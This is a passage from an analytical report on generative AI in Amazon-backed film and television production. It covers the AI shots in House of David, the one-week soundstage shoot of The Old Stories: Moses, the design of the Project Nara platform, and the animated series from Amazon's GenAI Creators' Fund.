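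It is less clear where the walls stood. The Miami Herald reports that the production, which had previously filmed only in Greece, moved part of the shoot to an LED wall in Los Angeles. Daoud remembered a small wall at the European location, and Vu supplied two "massive" walls but did not say where. The production may well have used LED walls in both places.

### What counts as an AI shot

Reported counts of the AI shots in season 2 range from 253 to 400. The panel in October 2025 gave 253. Later that month, TheWrap reported between 350 and 400, based on Wonder Project's comparison of the two seasons. According to Chattaway in *Newsbites*, Erwin put the number at more than 350 in February 2026. The Miami Herald reported 400 in May.

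| Source | Season 1 | Season 2 | Growth | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised | 73 | 253 | 3.5 times | shots using AI "in some fashion" |
| TheWrap | about 70 | 350–400 | 5 to 5.7 times | "AI-generated images" |
| Chattaway | 73 | over 350 | at least 4.8 times | "AI-generated shots" |
| Miami Herald | 70 | 400 | 5.7 times | "AI-generated scenes" and "shots" |

The lower number may come from an earlier count or a narrower definition. The range of 350 to 400 shots is 4.8 to 5.5 times the 73 in season 1, which fits the "5x" in TheWrap's headline. None of these accounts gives the total number of effects shots in season 2, so the share made with AI can't be compared with season 1's 8.6%. If the total had stayed at 850, 400 shots would be 47%, but a season with so many battles probably had more effects shots.

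Scenes, shots and images are not interchangeable units. A scene may contain dozens of shots, and a four-second shot at 24 frames a second contains 96 images. "AI-generated" is also too strong a term for a shot in which an actor was filmed with a camera and software added a crowd behind him. A shot with a distant row of generated tents counts the same as one with an entire generated battlefield. A shot filmed in front of a generated background on an LED wall might not be counted as an effects shot at all if nobody altered it afterwards.

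Press reports have overstated how much AI was used. The Polish site naEKRANIE.pl's *Cała scena z serialu Prime Video wygenerowana przez AI* (2025) said that AI had created the whole Goliath sequence. But in the studio's announcement, reprinted as The Movie Boards' *House of David One of the First Shows to Use AI*, Erwin said that real actors had performed it. He also said that the "entire scene is driven with generative AI tools", which was easy to misread. Vu's announcement of its work on season 2 quotes the same phrase as describing "the opening sequence", though Erwin had said it months earlier about the Goliath sequence.

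### How audiences and critics responded

Season 1 had 22 million viewers in its first 17 days, and the studio ranked it among Prime Video's ten biggest debuts of a new series in the United States. By October 2025 the figure was 44 million worldwide. Erwin said this was more than all the cinema tickets sold for his films, although people are more likely to watch an episode included in their subscription than to buy a ticket. It is unclear from the announcements how much of an episode a person had to watch to count as a viewer.

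The Goliath sequence can't have caused the early success, because it was in episode 6, which came out around 20 March 2025. The first three episodes came out at the end of February, so the 17 days were over by the middle of March. Viewers had already come for the story, the genre or the marketing. The later figures can show at most that the sequence did not drive them away.

Season 2 has no comparable figure, because it opened on 5 October 2025 on Wonder Project's own subscription channel, which was available only in the United States. Wonder Project reported more than half a million subscriptions in the first three weeks, but the channel offered a seven-day free trial and carried other titles, so that number is weak evidence about the battles. Prime Video renewed the series in July 2026, and Christian Daily International's *'House of David' renewed for Season 3* again put the audience at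 over 40 million.

The few reactions to the images are mixed. mxdwn called the Goliath sequence "visually stunning". naEKRANIE.pl asked in its headline whether it was a revolution or a downfall, and described generative AI as harmful to artists. Daoud, who saw the opening battle of season 2 at the panel, thought it looked like a regular battle scene, though a viewer who knew about the AI could pick out some of the shots. He is enthusiastic about the technology, and the filmmakers chose the clip he saw. A fair test would be to show the scenes to people who had not been told about the AI and ask what they noticed.

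Much of the criticism is about the use of AI itself more than how the show looks. The filmmaker Justine Bateman told Wired that Hollywood already has more workers than jobs, so the only problem AI solves is how a chief executive can increase profits. Erwin argues that cheaper production will lead to more work.

### A precedent for AI Studio?

Albert Cheng and Erwin presented the series at the NATPE trade conference on 4 February 2026, the day Reuters published its interview with Cheng. NATPE Global's *AI in Action* promised that the session would reveal "the tools, collaboration, and learnings" behind the series. The Reuters report, republished by Interaksyon, describes the battles of season 2 as larger in scale and lower in cost, and a reader could easily conclude that AI Studio had made them.

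The dates rule out a role for Cheng's unit in most of the work. Season 1 had finished by April 2025, four months before Cheng got his new job. McCarty's *HOUSE OF DAVID Cast Already Hard at Work on Season 2* cites an Instagram post by Erwin that shows the cast at work in Greece in Easter week. Gunn puts the start even earlier, saying in Nerdtropolis' *Jon Gunn on Expanding the Epic World of House of David* that they were already shooting season 2 when season 1 aired. Season 2 opened about six weeks after Cheng's appointment, so his unit might have helped with the last of the post-production, but it can't have designed the method.

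The production also did not depend on Amazon's own AI models. The named video and image tools came from outside companies, including Runway, Kling and Midjourney, and Vu provided the LED walls. Amazon contributed money, the expertise of people like Del Conte, and legal approval. Erwin joked that he got the approval by calling every lawyer at the company and bludgeoning them into saying yes. *House of David* therefore doesn't show that Amazon's own models in Project Nara work. It does help explain why Amazon would want a single platform, since a team that moves every shot through a dozen separate programs has to convert and track many files.

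The series also suited the technology unusually well. The hosts of Denoised pointed out that the desert setting, quick cuts and dirt hide imperfections, and that viewers have no photographs of the ancient world to compare with the show. A conversation in a modern kitchen in steady daylight would be harder to fake. Most importantly, the leading characters had real actors' faces, so the series does not show whether a generated character can carry an episode, as an animated series made with AI requires.

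The filmmakers' skill also mattered. Erwin is a former animator who used the tools himself, and Thomas, who directed two episodes of season 2, specializes in generative AI. Cheng wants tools for filmmakers in general, many of whom have neither background. Much of the praise also comes from companies trying to win customers. Runway and Vu published their own accounts, and Kling AI (2025) paid for a trade magazine article about the "dozens" of final shots that AI had generated.

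Season 3 could be a better test, since it is the first that the crew has filmed since AI Studio opened. Wonder Project (2026) announced on 18 September that production was under way in Greece. The announcement doesn't mention AI or Project Nara. AV Club's *The House Of David is closing up shop* (2026) reported that the season will be the last, but Erwin had planned a trilogy from the start.

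## How was Moses filmed in one week on a soundstage?

Between the second and third seasons of *House of David*, Jon Erwin made a much shorter companion to it, *The Old Stories: Moses*. Ben Kingsley plays Moses and O-T Fagbenle plays Pharaoh. David's father tells the story to a group of children over three episodes, which cover the burning bush, the plagues of Egypt and the crossing of the Red Sea. Erwin could film it in a week because it is short, has few speaking parts and used LED screens, partial sets and generated images instead of locations.

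### Twenty weeks from idea to release

Erwin had the idea over Christmas 2025, wrote the script in January and used AI to make a four-minute trailer, according to the Miami Herald. Amazon approved the series that month. Kingsley had only a short gap before his next job, so the shoot had to be quick. TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up* reported that Erwin told an industry conference, "we prepped it in three weeks, and shot it in a week". The crew of about 100 shot the series in March on Amazon MGM Studios' lot in Culver City and never left Los Angeles.

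The week covers only the shoot, not the time taken to finish the series. The first episode came out on 14 May, at least six weeks after the shoot, which left time for more work on the images. Erwin also says that *Moses* employed 600 people in Los Angeles, a number that must include many who were never on the stage.

The series is also short. The Bible Artist's *The Old Stories*, a review on a site about biblical films and series, lists the first episode at 18 minutes, and the other two run about 20 minutes each. The week produced about an hour of drama, or 8 to 12 minutes for each day of filming. Conventional television dramas often film five or six minutes a day. Erwin worked faster, but some of his minutes consist largely of generated crowds and scenery, which took up little of the actors' time.

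### LED walls before generative AI

Virtual production was well established by then. Disney's *The Mandalorian* made it famous in 2019, using huge LED screens to display forests, deserts and spaceships. Unlike a green screen, the LED screens let the actors see the setting.

The picture on the wall has to change as the camera moves, because near objects should slide past distant ones. Sensors follow the camera, and a game engine such as Unreal redraws the setting from the camera's new position many times a second. Suppose the camera is D metres from the wall and the setting includes an object that should appear to be Z metres from the camera. If the camera moves sideways by x metres, the object's image has to move along the wall by

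x · (1 − D/Z)

If the camera is six metres from the wall and moves one metre sideways, the image of a rock 12 metres away has to shift by half a metre on the wall, and the image of a mountain six kilometres away by almost a full metre. The computer needs the distance to everything in the scene to calculate these shifts, so this method requires a 3D model of the setting.

A virtual art department builds the model. The *Ripple Effect White Paper* (2021) from ETC@USC, a film technology centre at the University of Southern California, lists many of the tasks. Artists scan real objects and places with lasers or reconstruct them from photographs, then simplify the models so the computer can draw them fast enough. The crew tests the result on the wall and lines up the virtual ground with the real floor. It also has to avoid "double" defocus, in which the lens blurs a background that is already blurred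 on the wall. All this took months on shows like *The Mandalorian*.

### Generating the setting during the shoot

Erwin calls his method hybrid filmmaking. He says his team can create a digital setting in "three or four days, not 10 weeks", which is fast enough for artists to work on some settings while the crew films in others. The team can also change the time of day or add background figures almost immediately.

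Editors and AI artists also work on the stage. They receive the footage within minutes of each take, add generated material and show the director and cast a nearly finished sequence. If a generated crowd makes an actor's gesture look too small, the actor can repeat it while everyone is still in costume.

The speed makes camera movement a problem. Because a generated clip is flat, the computer can't shift the rock and the mountain by different amounts as the camera moves. A crew can keep the camera fairly still, or artists can cut the picture into a few layers and assign each one a distance. They can also build a simple 3D set and have an AI model repaint it, as they did for season 2 of *House of David*. It is unclear which method Erwin used for *Moses*.

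For the parting of the Red Sea, the team wrote text prompts for video models from Kling and Luma and tried 18 variations. Erwin generated the water and waves in less than an hour, while a traditional effects team would have needed weeks to simulate them. The crew then showed a tidal wave on a 360-degree LED wall so that Kingsley could react to it.

This is a good use of a video model. Its randomness changes a character's face in every run, but it helps when a director wants 18 different seas to choose from and viewers don't know what the right one looks like. The hour covers only generating the water. Fitting it to the wall and matching it from shot to shot would take more time.

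In the palace scenes, Moses and Pharaoh talk in a hallway whose columns were cardboard boxes on set. AI artists "reskinned" the boxes with intricate carvings. The software can use the boxes to track each column's position and how its perspective changes as the camera moves. The boxes also cast real shadows, and an actor can walk around them. The software then has to generate only the surface, although the carvings still have to match from one angle to the next. Similarly, the crew built parts of some sets from sand and rock and used AI to extend them.

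The set had room for only 20 extras, and AI added hundreds more people. Extras near the camera can give the artists real costumes, light and movement to match when they generate the rest of the crowd. The generated people can stay further back, where their faces are small.

### Does de-ageing cross Erwin's line?

Erwin ruled out generating Kingsley's performance. He told the Los Angeles Times that facial expressions are "always real" because they are so intricate, and that replacing an actor was his "line in the sand". At the conference, Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, called for a film with an AI protagonist, and Erwin disagreed.

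But Erwin also used AI to make Kingsley, who was 82, look like a young Egyptian prince. This is compatible with a rule against replacing actors, because Kingsley gave the performance and helped design the character. Erwin had imagined a bald Moses, and Kingsley's suggestions led to weathered hair and a moustache. Without de-ageing, though, the production would probably have hired a younger actor to play the prince, so actors can still lose parts because of the technique.

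De-ageing is harder to reconcile with the statement that the face is always real. Much of the visible ageing in a face is around the eyes and mouth, where small expressions also show, so the software has to alter the area that Erwin considers too intricate to generate. How much of the performance survives depends on the method. Smoothing the skin leaves most of it intact, while generating a new face from the actor's movements may keep only the timing and the larger expressions. It is unclear which method Erwin used.

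The rule also doesn't protect extras, since AI-generated Israelites cheer, panic and flee in their place. In practice, Erwin seems to require a human actor for every leading character but allow AI to change the actor's appearance.

### Innovative Dreams

Erwin turned the method into a business, Innovative Dreams, which he launched on 16 April 2026, a month before *Moses* came out. It is a standalone company within Wonder Project's studio division, with Erwin as chief executive, according to Luma's launch statement (2026). Luma develops AI tools for the company, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, provides backing and computing. AWS has also invested in Luma.

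The company offers production services, visual effects and post-production, and has a research lab and an LED stage in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles. It plans to rent its facilities to other studios and train filmmakers there. Customers would work with Luma Agents, AI agents that handle text, images, video and sound. BusinessGhana's *Luma launches AI powered production studio with faith focused Wonder Project*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, describes teams using the agents to change sets, props and lighting in real time.

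*Moses*, the company's first project, wasn't an outside commission, because Wonder Project produced it. The launch statement promised work for other studios "in the coming months" but named none. In May an AWS executive cited the collaboration as part of Amazon's wider investment in AI filmmaking, also without naming a client, according to TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund*. *The Future of Filmmaking With AI* (Vogel, 2026), which announced a September panel on hybrid production with Erwin, doesn't name one either. The public evidence for the method therefore still comes from its inventor's own show. The lack of named clients is little guide to demand, since studios often keep such contracts private and five months is a short time in film production.

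### Good scenes and artificial crowds

Many of the reviews came from religious publications, which write for the audience Wonder Project wants to reach. The Bible Artist, which reviewed all three episodes, thought the burning bush worked well but found the generated slaves in the first episode "pretty glaring". It praised the second episode's scenes between Kingsley and Fagbenle and accepted the generated plagues and landscapes, but thought the generated people had an "uncanny valley effect", the unease that almost-human figures can cause.

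The third episode relies most on crowds and spectacle, and The Bible Artist considered it the weakest. The reviewer found it hard to care about artificial people the story had never introduced. Kingsley was also less impressive, perhaps because he had to act opposite an imaginary crowd, which couldn't react to him the way an actor can react to a wave on an LED wall.

Religion Unplugged's review of *The Old Stories* was harsher. Joseph Holmes compared the generated extras to a screensaver and spent much of the series trying to work out which people were real. This is a serious problem for Erwin's approach, because a viewer who is unsure which faces are real may distrust the real performances too.

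Other reviews were favorable. Asay, in *The Old Stories*, a review for the Christian site Plugged In, called Kingsley "utterly believable" as both prince and shepherd, though the review lists only the first episode. Family Theater found the series visually stunning and its effects seamlessly blended into the drama.

There is less evidence about ordinary viewers. The series opened on Wonder Project's American subscription channel, which cost $8.99 a month on top of Prime, with a wider release on Prime Video to follow. Nine days after the premiere, *The Old Stories* had no critic or audience score on Rotten Tomatoes.

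### Could the method work for other genres?

The Bible Artist compared the first episode to a short stage play with special effects, and thought the format helped explain how Erwin had made it so quickly. Two people talk for much of the time, and a narrator covers the gaps in the story. Most viewers already know what happens, so the script can leave out much of the explanation. A thriller with a new plot and a dozen important characters would need many more filmed scenes, and generating the backgrounds faster would not shorten the actors' scenes.

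The method should transfer best to stories with a small cast in places that are expensive or impossible to visit, such as a spaceship or a ship in a storm. Google Cloud describes an example with a modern setting, the Korean horror film *Apartment*, whose makers shot every performance in four days on a green-screen stage and used virtual environments for the building, its corridors and the view from its windows. Google supplied the image generators, so its account is partly advertising, but it shows that a very short shoot is possible outside biblical drama.

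Sunlit exteriors are harder to film on an LED stage than night scenes or a torchlit palace. The sun is a small, strong light that casts sharp shadows, while a wall of panels gives off a broad, soft light. In VFX Voice, the magazine of the Visual Effects Society, a member of the team behind *Fallout* describes considering whether to remove some panels and shine a strong lamp through the gap, and worrying that the light would spill across the set and spoil the effect.

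A long series also keeps returning to the same places, so a generated street has to keep the same doors and windows for a whole season. *Moses* had to keep its settings consistent for only an hour. Some dramas have little use for generated settings. A hospital series such as *The Pitt* can build its main set once and reuse it in every episode, and its actors need beds and equipment they can touch.

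## How does Project Nara work?

Project Nara is an online workspace where a production team plans shots, generates and edits footage, and reviews the results. It runs on several AI models, some from outside companies and others that Amazon trained on its own films and series. Jon Erwin's team used about 30 separate tools on the second season of *House of David*, and Amazon wants Nara to bring much of that work into one place.

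AI Studio presented the platform on 27 May 2026 at AI on the Lot, a media conference in Culver City. According to TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders*, only Amazon MGM Studios and the creators it selects and funds through its GenAI Creators' Fund can use it. Amazon's *Lead Support Engineer, AI Studios Engineering* (2026), a job advertisement from 10 March, already used the name Nara. Amazon advertised for one engineer to handle every request for help from Nara's users and build AI agents to share the work. Masunaga described the platform as still in beta in June. Amazon MGM Studios has also told job applicants that live-action, animated and franchise productions "run on Nara today", but did not name any.

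Most public information about Project Nara's design comes from the May announcement, which TV Technology reported in detail, and from job advertisements. The announcement describes each feature in only a few words. The advertisements are more specific, but they mix what engineers have built with what Amazon wants them to build.

### A shared workspace with AI agents

In Nara, the whole production team can generate video, edit it, comment on it and follow its progress in real time. On an ordinary production, the storyboard artist, the effects company and the editor may each have their own copy of a shot, so a director's note on version 7 is little use to someone still working on version 6. *Amazon's Next Big Bet* quotes early job advertisements that described a "unified workspace" for storyboards, character design, animation and other work.

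For live action, Amazon MGM Studios wanted a programme manager to check that new features fit how effects supervisors approve shots. Approval steps are the closest Nara comes to keeping the February promise that people would take part at every stage.

Amazon says that Nara's AI agents keep the creative context of a production and carry it from one title to the next. A language model has no information about an unreleased show, so other software has to supply the relevant material with each request. Suppose an artist on a series about the fisherwoman in the grey wool coat asks for a close-up of her in episode 3. The agent would need to find her design, the approved pictures of the harbour and the director's note that her coat is now torn. This would save the artist a lot of searching. It should also help keep the images consistent, because every request would include the same references.

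Amazon also promises "compounding intelligence", meaning that each production should make the next one faster. Some of this may come from ordinary record-keeping rather than, as the phrase suggests, a model that learns from every show. Amazon MGM Studios advertised for someone to catalogue experiments, tool comparisons and working methods, turn the successes into guides, and feed production data into an "intelligent knowledge layer". An agent could then look up which settings worked for rain, for example, without anyone retraining a model.

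### Choosing a model for each task

Nara sends each task to the AI model that Amazon considers best for it. This partly fulfils the February promise to let filmmakers choose among models from more than one supplier, but Amazon has not said whether an artist can override Nara's choice.

The model with the lowest price per clip may not be the cheapest to use. Suppose one attempt costs c, an artist's time to check it costs r, and a share p of the attempts is good enough. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a usable clip costs on average

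(c + r) / p

In a hypothetical example, a cheap model costs $2 per clip and produces a usable one 10% of the time, while an expensive model costs $6 and does so 50% of the time. If checking each clip costs $3, a usable clip costs an average of (2 + 3) / 0.1 = $50 with the cheap model and (6 + 3) / 0.5 = $18 with the expensive one.

Nara would need a separate estimate of p for each kind of task, since a model may generate smoke well but hands badly. AI Studio could get these estimates by recording which clips artists keep and running its own trials. Amazon MGM Studios advertised for someone to help organise test shoots of outside companies' tools.

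Switching models can also make shots inconsistent. Two models trained on different footage will render skin, shadows and movement differently, even from the same reference picture, so a cut could look wrong if Nara sent the wide shot to one and the close-up to the other. Using one model for a character throughout a scene, and other models for separate elements such as smoke, would be safer. Amazon has not explained how Nara handles this.

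### Models trained on Amazon's films

Cheng says that current video generators are built for social media and that creators often complain that AI "will not do what you want it to do", according to The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform*. To address this, Amazon combines outside models with its own. It says that together they can keep characters consistent, movement smooth and details continuous from shot to shot, and that no single model can do all of this. This is the main way Amazon is trying to meet the February promise about consistency. Prime Video had earlier advertised for a scientist to work on the same problem for an AI animation platform.

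Amazon MGM Studios calls its animation models "Genies" and is also building AI assistants for live action and visual effects. AI Studio uses an internal system called CreativeFlux to train the models and to run them when an artist makes a request. In one advertisement for the CreativeFlux team, Amazon MGM Studios mentions image, video and audio models. In another, it says the reasoning models behind Nara's agent also run on CreativeFlux. Amazon therefore seems to train or adapt some of its own language models, in addition to using the outside providers that Reuters mentioned in February.

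A film library is probably too small to train a general video model from scratch. Even 10,000 two-hour films would total 20,000 hours, or 0.2% of the 10 million hours that Tencent's team started with for HunyuanVideo 1.5. AI Studio probably fine-tunes a model already trained on a much larger collection, using Amazon's films. Amazon MGM Studios lists "model fine-tuning plans" among a programme manager's duties. If AI Studio does work this way, Amazon's statement that it trained the models on its own films describes only the last stage of training, and the data used earlier matters for copyright.

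Training on the library should help most with existing franchises. A long-running cartoon provides thousands of pictures of the same character from every angle, but the library has none of a new character like the fisherwoman. The three series Amazon announced in May all came from outside creators, so its library probably had few or no pictures of their characters.

### Links to artists' software and the camera

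The links to Maya, Blender, Nuke, Unreal Engine and Adobe's programs address another of the February promises. Amazon's job advertisements also mention Storyboard Pro, a storyboarding program, and suggest that artists will be able to use the AI models from inside all of these programs. An animator could then pose a figure in Maya, ask for a finished version and get it back without exporting any files. Amazon has not said whether the links transfer anything more than finished clips.

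Amazon says that Nara also preserves camera data from the set to the end of production. A digital camera can record the lens, the focus distance and the exact time of each frame, but productions often lose some of this information as files pass from company to company. An artist who knows the focal length can much more easily give a generated harbour the same perspective as the filmed actor. The February promises did not cover preserving this data, but doing so would support Cheng's claim in March that a crew can see near-final images the same day.

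Project Nara's camera link probably builds on a system Amazon MGM Studios already had for sending footage to the cloud. Greg Young, the studio's head of production technology, described that system in a December 2025 talk that Kazuya transcribed by machine in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, though Young did not mention Nara. Crews upload footage over mobile or satellite connections, software checks that the files arrive undamaged, and editors can work on them from anywhere. During a Nordic edition of the comedy show *LOL*, a team in Los Angeles, 5,000 miles away, worked with 40 camera feeds with a delay of less than a second. Footage from the first season of *The Rings of Power* had sometimes taken weeks to reach the next stage of production, so Young's team turned an electric car into a mobile uplink for remote locations. About 70 productions used parts of the system in 2025.

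### One shot, step by step

Suppose the fisherwoman's series is animated, and the director wants a shot of her throwing a rope to a boy on the quay at dusk. The table separates what Amazon has described in its announcement and advertisements from what its engineers have probably built.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The director requests the shot | Agents keep the production's creative context | An agent finds the script page, both characters' designs and the approved harbour |
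| An artist sets the framing | Nara connects to Storyboard Pro and Maya | The drawing or posed figure goes to the video model as a guide |
| Nara chooses a model | It routes each task to the model it rates best | The characters go to one of Amazon's animation models, and the water perhaps to an outside one |
| The model makes the clip | Nara generates video in the workspace | It makes several versions, and software removes those in which her face has changed |
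| The team reviews it | Team members comment and track progress | The director asks for a longer rope, and Nara regenerates only that part of the picture |
| An artist finishes it | Nara connects to Nuke and Adobe's programs | The artist matches the colours to the next shot and repairs small errors |
| Nara records the work | It tracks the provenance of the material | The log lists the models, the reference pictures and the people involved |

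Most of the difficult steps are inferred. Any modern video generator can produce a woman with a rope, so Nara's value depends on whether it finds the right references, detects when a face is wrong and changes the rope without changing the boy.

### What Amazon has not published

Amazon has not published consistency scores for Nara, so outsiders can't compare it with the video systems that researchers have tested. The company also has not named the outside video models or said how large its own models are, what data they were trained on before the studio's films, or how long the training took.

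It has not given an error rate either, though one would be especially useful. An 11-minute cartoon episode with an average shot length of four seconds has 165 shots. If 5% of them came out of Nara with a visible mistake, artists would have to find and repair about eight. At 30%, they would have about 50 to fix, which could take up much of the time saved.

AI Studio probably has some of these figures. Its advertisements describe automated tests that check whether a new version of a model performs worse than the old one, and a manager who tracks savings in money and time.

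Public events since May have added little to what is known about Nara. AWS (2026) previewed its programme for IBC, a broadcasting trade show held in Amsterdam in September. The listed demonstrations from Amazon's entertainment businesses included basketball coverage, automatic recaps and cloud gaming, but not Nara. The most closely related session was a talk on hybrid filmmaking by Adam Jones of Innovative Dreams. Some filmmakers may see more in private, since Amazon MGM Studios advertised for someone to give visitors live demonstrations tailored to the kind of film they make. Amazon would prepare these demonstrations itself, so they could not replace independent testing.

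### Outside models and the end of Nova Reel

Outside companies release better video models every few months, and a platform that works with many models can adopt them quickly. One example is Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, which China Daily reports has most of its paying users outside China. Kling AI (2026) claimed in a press release that its models had made the vast majority of the AI shots in the first two seasons of *House of David*. The company was promoting its product and the producers have not published a breakdown, but they certainly used Kling. The company also advertised native 4K video in the release, which would remove one of the obstacles to using generated footage on a large screen.

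Amazon has not named Kling as one of Nara's models. The companies it mentioned in May were Luma and fal. Samira Bakhtiar, who runs the media and entertainment business at AWS, described both as AWS partners, and VentureBeat also reports that fal has a partnership with AWS. This does not necessarily mean that Nara uses either company. fal would be a convenient supplier because it gives customers access to many companies' models without having to run the computers themselves.

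But a supplier can raise its price, replace a model or withdraw it mid-season. If the new version draws the fisherwoman's face differently, the production has to redo finished shots or persuade the supplier to keep the old version running. The studio may also need to send pictures of unreleased characters to an outside model. Keeping the February promise that such material will stay out of other models then depends on the contract and on whose computers run the model.

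Amazon can also discontinue its own products. In *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, Constantin (2026) reported on 30 July that the company was phasing out most of its Nova family of general-purpose AI models, including the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas. Existing customers still get support, but Amazon has moved its resources to a single new model, which it planned to present at its re:Invent conference.

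No public evidence shows that Nara used Reel. Amazon describes Nara's video models as third-party models and models trained on the studio's own films, and Reel is neither. But Nara could in principle send a task to any model, and Amazon has not ruled Reel out. Even if Nara did use Reel, the wind-down would not have stopped productions at once, because support continues. Over time, Nara will depend more on AI Studio's own scientists and on outside suppliers, unless Amazon's new model also generates good video.

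### How other studios get their tools

By March 2026, Netflix had announced a deal to buy Ben Affleck's startup, which uses AI in post-production, according to Axios. A purchase brings in a finished product and the people who understand it, but Netflix still has to fit both into its own way of working. Barmack (2026), in *Amazon Has TV's First Fully AI-Made Series. There's No Going Back*, calls this the back door because the AI enters production largely out of the audience's sight.

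Barmack mentions the independent film company A24's deal with Google DeepMind but does not give its terms. Google makes the Veo video models, and such a partnership could give a small studio early access to new models without the cost of training its own. The studio would then depend heavily on one developer's plans.

Studios can also buy a platform, such as EngineLab AI's secure version of ComfyUI, a program in which artists connect AI models into a chain. AWS News (2026) says this version runs inside the customer's AWS account, trains custom models there and records which models the artists used. Adobe will train a video model on a customer's films through its Firefly Foundry service, which Adobe's Ersin Yumer demonstrated at another *AWS re:Invent 2025* session.

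A competitor could assemble many of the same parts, some of them from AWS, although Bakhtiar called Amazon's system the only "end-to-end" one in the industry. Amazon is unusual in owning the cloud service, the studio and the streaming service. Its engineers can sit beside effects artists and see where problems arise in their work, and it can pay creators to try unfinished tools and then show the results on Prime Video.

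The disadvantage of a closed platform is its lack of outside customers. Professional software normally has to win over studios that can compare it with competing products and leave if it disappoints them. The creators in Amazon's fund get Nara together with a grant and the chance of a series, so their use of it is weaker evidence of its quality. *Amazon's Next Big Bet* suggested that Amazon might eventually license the software to other studios, which would be a much harder test.

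## What did the closed beta produce, and why did one creator withdraw?

The closed beta produced three animated pilots that Amazon chose to turn into children's series for Prime Video, which it announced on 27 May 2026. Two days later Jorge R. Gutierrez, the best known of the series' creators, dropped out and apologised after fans and fellow artists attacked him for working with generative AI. The illustrator who created the main character of one of the other two series called for a boycott.

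### Five weeks, eight weeks or two months

Amazon asked its testers to make an animated short with Project Nara, and Masunaga reports that they had eight weeks. The Decoder, citing Albert Cheng's interview with Variety, reports that the three successful teams each had five weeks to produce a pilot, a trial episode that helps a studio decide whether to order a series. Gutierrez said he went from his first pitch to Amazon's approval in two months.

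These figures probably cover different periods. If production took five weeks and the whole trial took eight, that leaves about three weeks for the pitch, the agreement with Amazon and the decision. Eight weeks is close to the two months Gutierrez remembered. It also fits the calendar, since a team that pitched in late March could have made its pilot in April and May. But Masunaga uses the eight-week figure for making the short, so some teams may have had longer than others.

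Gutierrez was used to spending two years on a pilot, according to Malay Mail's *Amazon MGM backs AI-created kids’ series* (2026), a reprint of an AFP report. Some of the apparent twelvefold gain, from two years to two months, may have nothing to do with AI. Development at a large studio often includes long waits while executives ask for changes or decide. Cheng's small unit both builds the tools and commissions programmes, so it could decide within weeks, and it could have done the same for a hand-drawn pilot. A fairer test would compare the five weeks of production with the time a conventional crew needs for a pilot of the same length and finish. Amazon did not give the pilots' running times in its announcement.

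The number of testers is also unknown. Masunaga's account implies that Amazon picked the three series from a larger group of shorts. The size of that group matters because three approvals out of four shorts would be a much better result than three out of 40.

In February, Cheng named three partners, Robert Stromberg, Kunal Nayyar and Colin Brady, but it is unclear what they worked on. Amazon mentioned none of them in its May announcement, and none of the approved series came from them. They may have advised on the software, made shorts that Amazon turned down, or started projects it has not announced.

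The announced results were all animation, although in February the unit had cited the live-action *House of David* as its example. An animated short suits a quick trial because it needs no sets, costumes or shoot. It is also a hard test of character consistency because it has no filmed actors. But viewers are likely to forgive more flaws in a cartoon animal than in a human face, so good results in animation would not guarantee good results in live action.

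### The GenAI Creators' Fund

The three series came out of the GenAI Creators' Fund, which Amazon MGM Studios and AWS launched publicly on the day they announced the shows. It supports three kinds of recipient, according to TV Technology:

- Professional filmmakers get help in developing ways to work with generative AI.
- Creators with very large online audiences, but no access to professional production tools, get grants for shorts and proofs of concept, which are samples that show whether an idea works.
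- Startups that build production software get advice from the studio and AWS, which can try out the software on real productions.

According to TheWrap, the startups get the same support as the online creators, which would include money, but the longer text in TV Technology mentions only expertise for the startups. Amazon has not disclosed the size of the grants.

In return, Amazon gets feedback on Nara. Cheng told Masunaga that the fund was for creators who wanted to try the tools and report back. He said Amazon also wanted to show that "storytelling is the thing that drives the content", and he hoped lower costs would let the studio hear from "a lot more voices".

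The first three recipients all had industry experience. Gutierrez has made films and series for major studios, and BuzzFeed is an established media company. Albie Hecht, the creator of the third series, is a former president of entertainment at the children's channel Nickelodeon, where he helped develop *SpongeBob SquarePants*. He now works for pocket.watch, a company that makes programmes with children's YouTube stars, so the large online audience belongs to his partner. Experienced people are a sensible choice for a first trial because they can tell a fault in the software from a fault in the story. But the results can't show whether Nara helps people who have never run a production.

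### The three series

Gutierrez's *Punky Duck* was about a duck and his best friend, Smiley Cat, in an exaggerated Los Angeles full of alien invasions, giant monsters and family melodrama. Masunaga calls it "stop-motion-style", meaning it imitated the technique of photographing puppets one frame at a time. Gutierrez wrote and directed the animated film *The Book of Life* and created *Maya and the Three* for Netflix.

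In Hecht's *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, a young K-pop band travels through space to Planet Goo, where it must put on a concert to bring back the music and save the aliens. Its heroine comes from an existing brand built around Diana Kidisyuk, a 12-year-old whose *Kids Diana Show* is one of the most followed channels on YouTube, according to Creative Bloq (2026).

BuzzFeed Studios' *Cupcake & Friends* follows a cupcake and her friends through a sleepover. The cupcake comes from an existing comic and web series, *The Good Advice Cupcake*.

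Only *Punky Duck* was a new idea; the other two series rely on characters who already have an audience. Cheng had argued that cheaper production would let studios take more risks. Gutierrez seemed to support this when he told Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, that getting a studio to take a chance on an original "feels like a miracle these days". When Gutierrez withdrew, Amazon lost its best example of such a risk. Two series are too few to show that Amazon has a policy of avoiding originals, though, and it may have wanted familiar names for its first attempt.

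### What Amazon showed, and what people did

Amazon showed the first images from the series at the AI on the Lot conference, and the creators went on stage to urge other artists to learn the tools. "The secret sauce is humans," Gutierrez said, according to Creative Tech Orbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*. He added that bad AI material would make original work look more original. Cheng called AI "addictive" and warned people not to let their brains go to waste. The audience, largely AI enthusiasts and people with a stake in the business, applauded him.

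How people and software divided the work is less clear. During the beta, Cheng described to Axios a "creator in the loop" approach in which people make the decisions. In May he told Variety that all three projects involved human actors and voice talent. BuzzFeed said that people would do the writing, storytelling and animation for *Cupcake & Friends*, with AI as a "creation tool".

Such statements could describe very different productions. An animator might draw the important poses and have Nara fill in the movement between them, or type a request and choose the best of ten clips. Either could count as animation by humans. The voice work is a little clearer, because a recorded performance gives the animation its timing and much of its emotion. Cheng has also mentioned crews of more than 100 people on some AI productions, but he may have been talking about live action. A full list of credits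 for one of the pilots, with each person's hours, would answer most of these questions.

### Punky Duck from Wednesday to Friday

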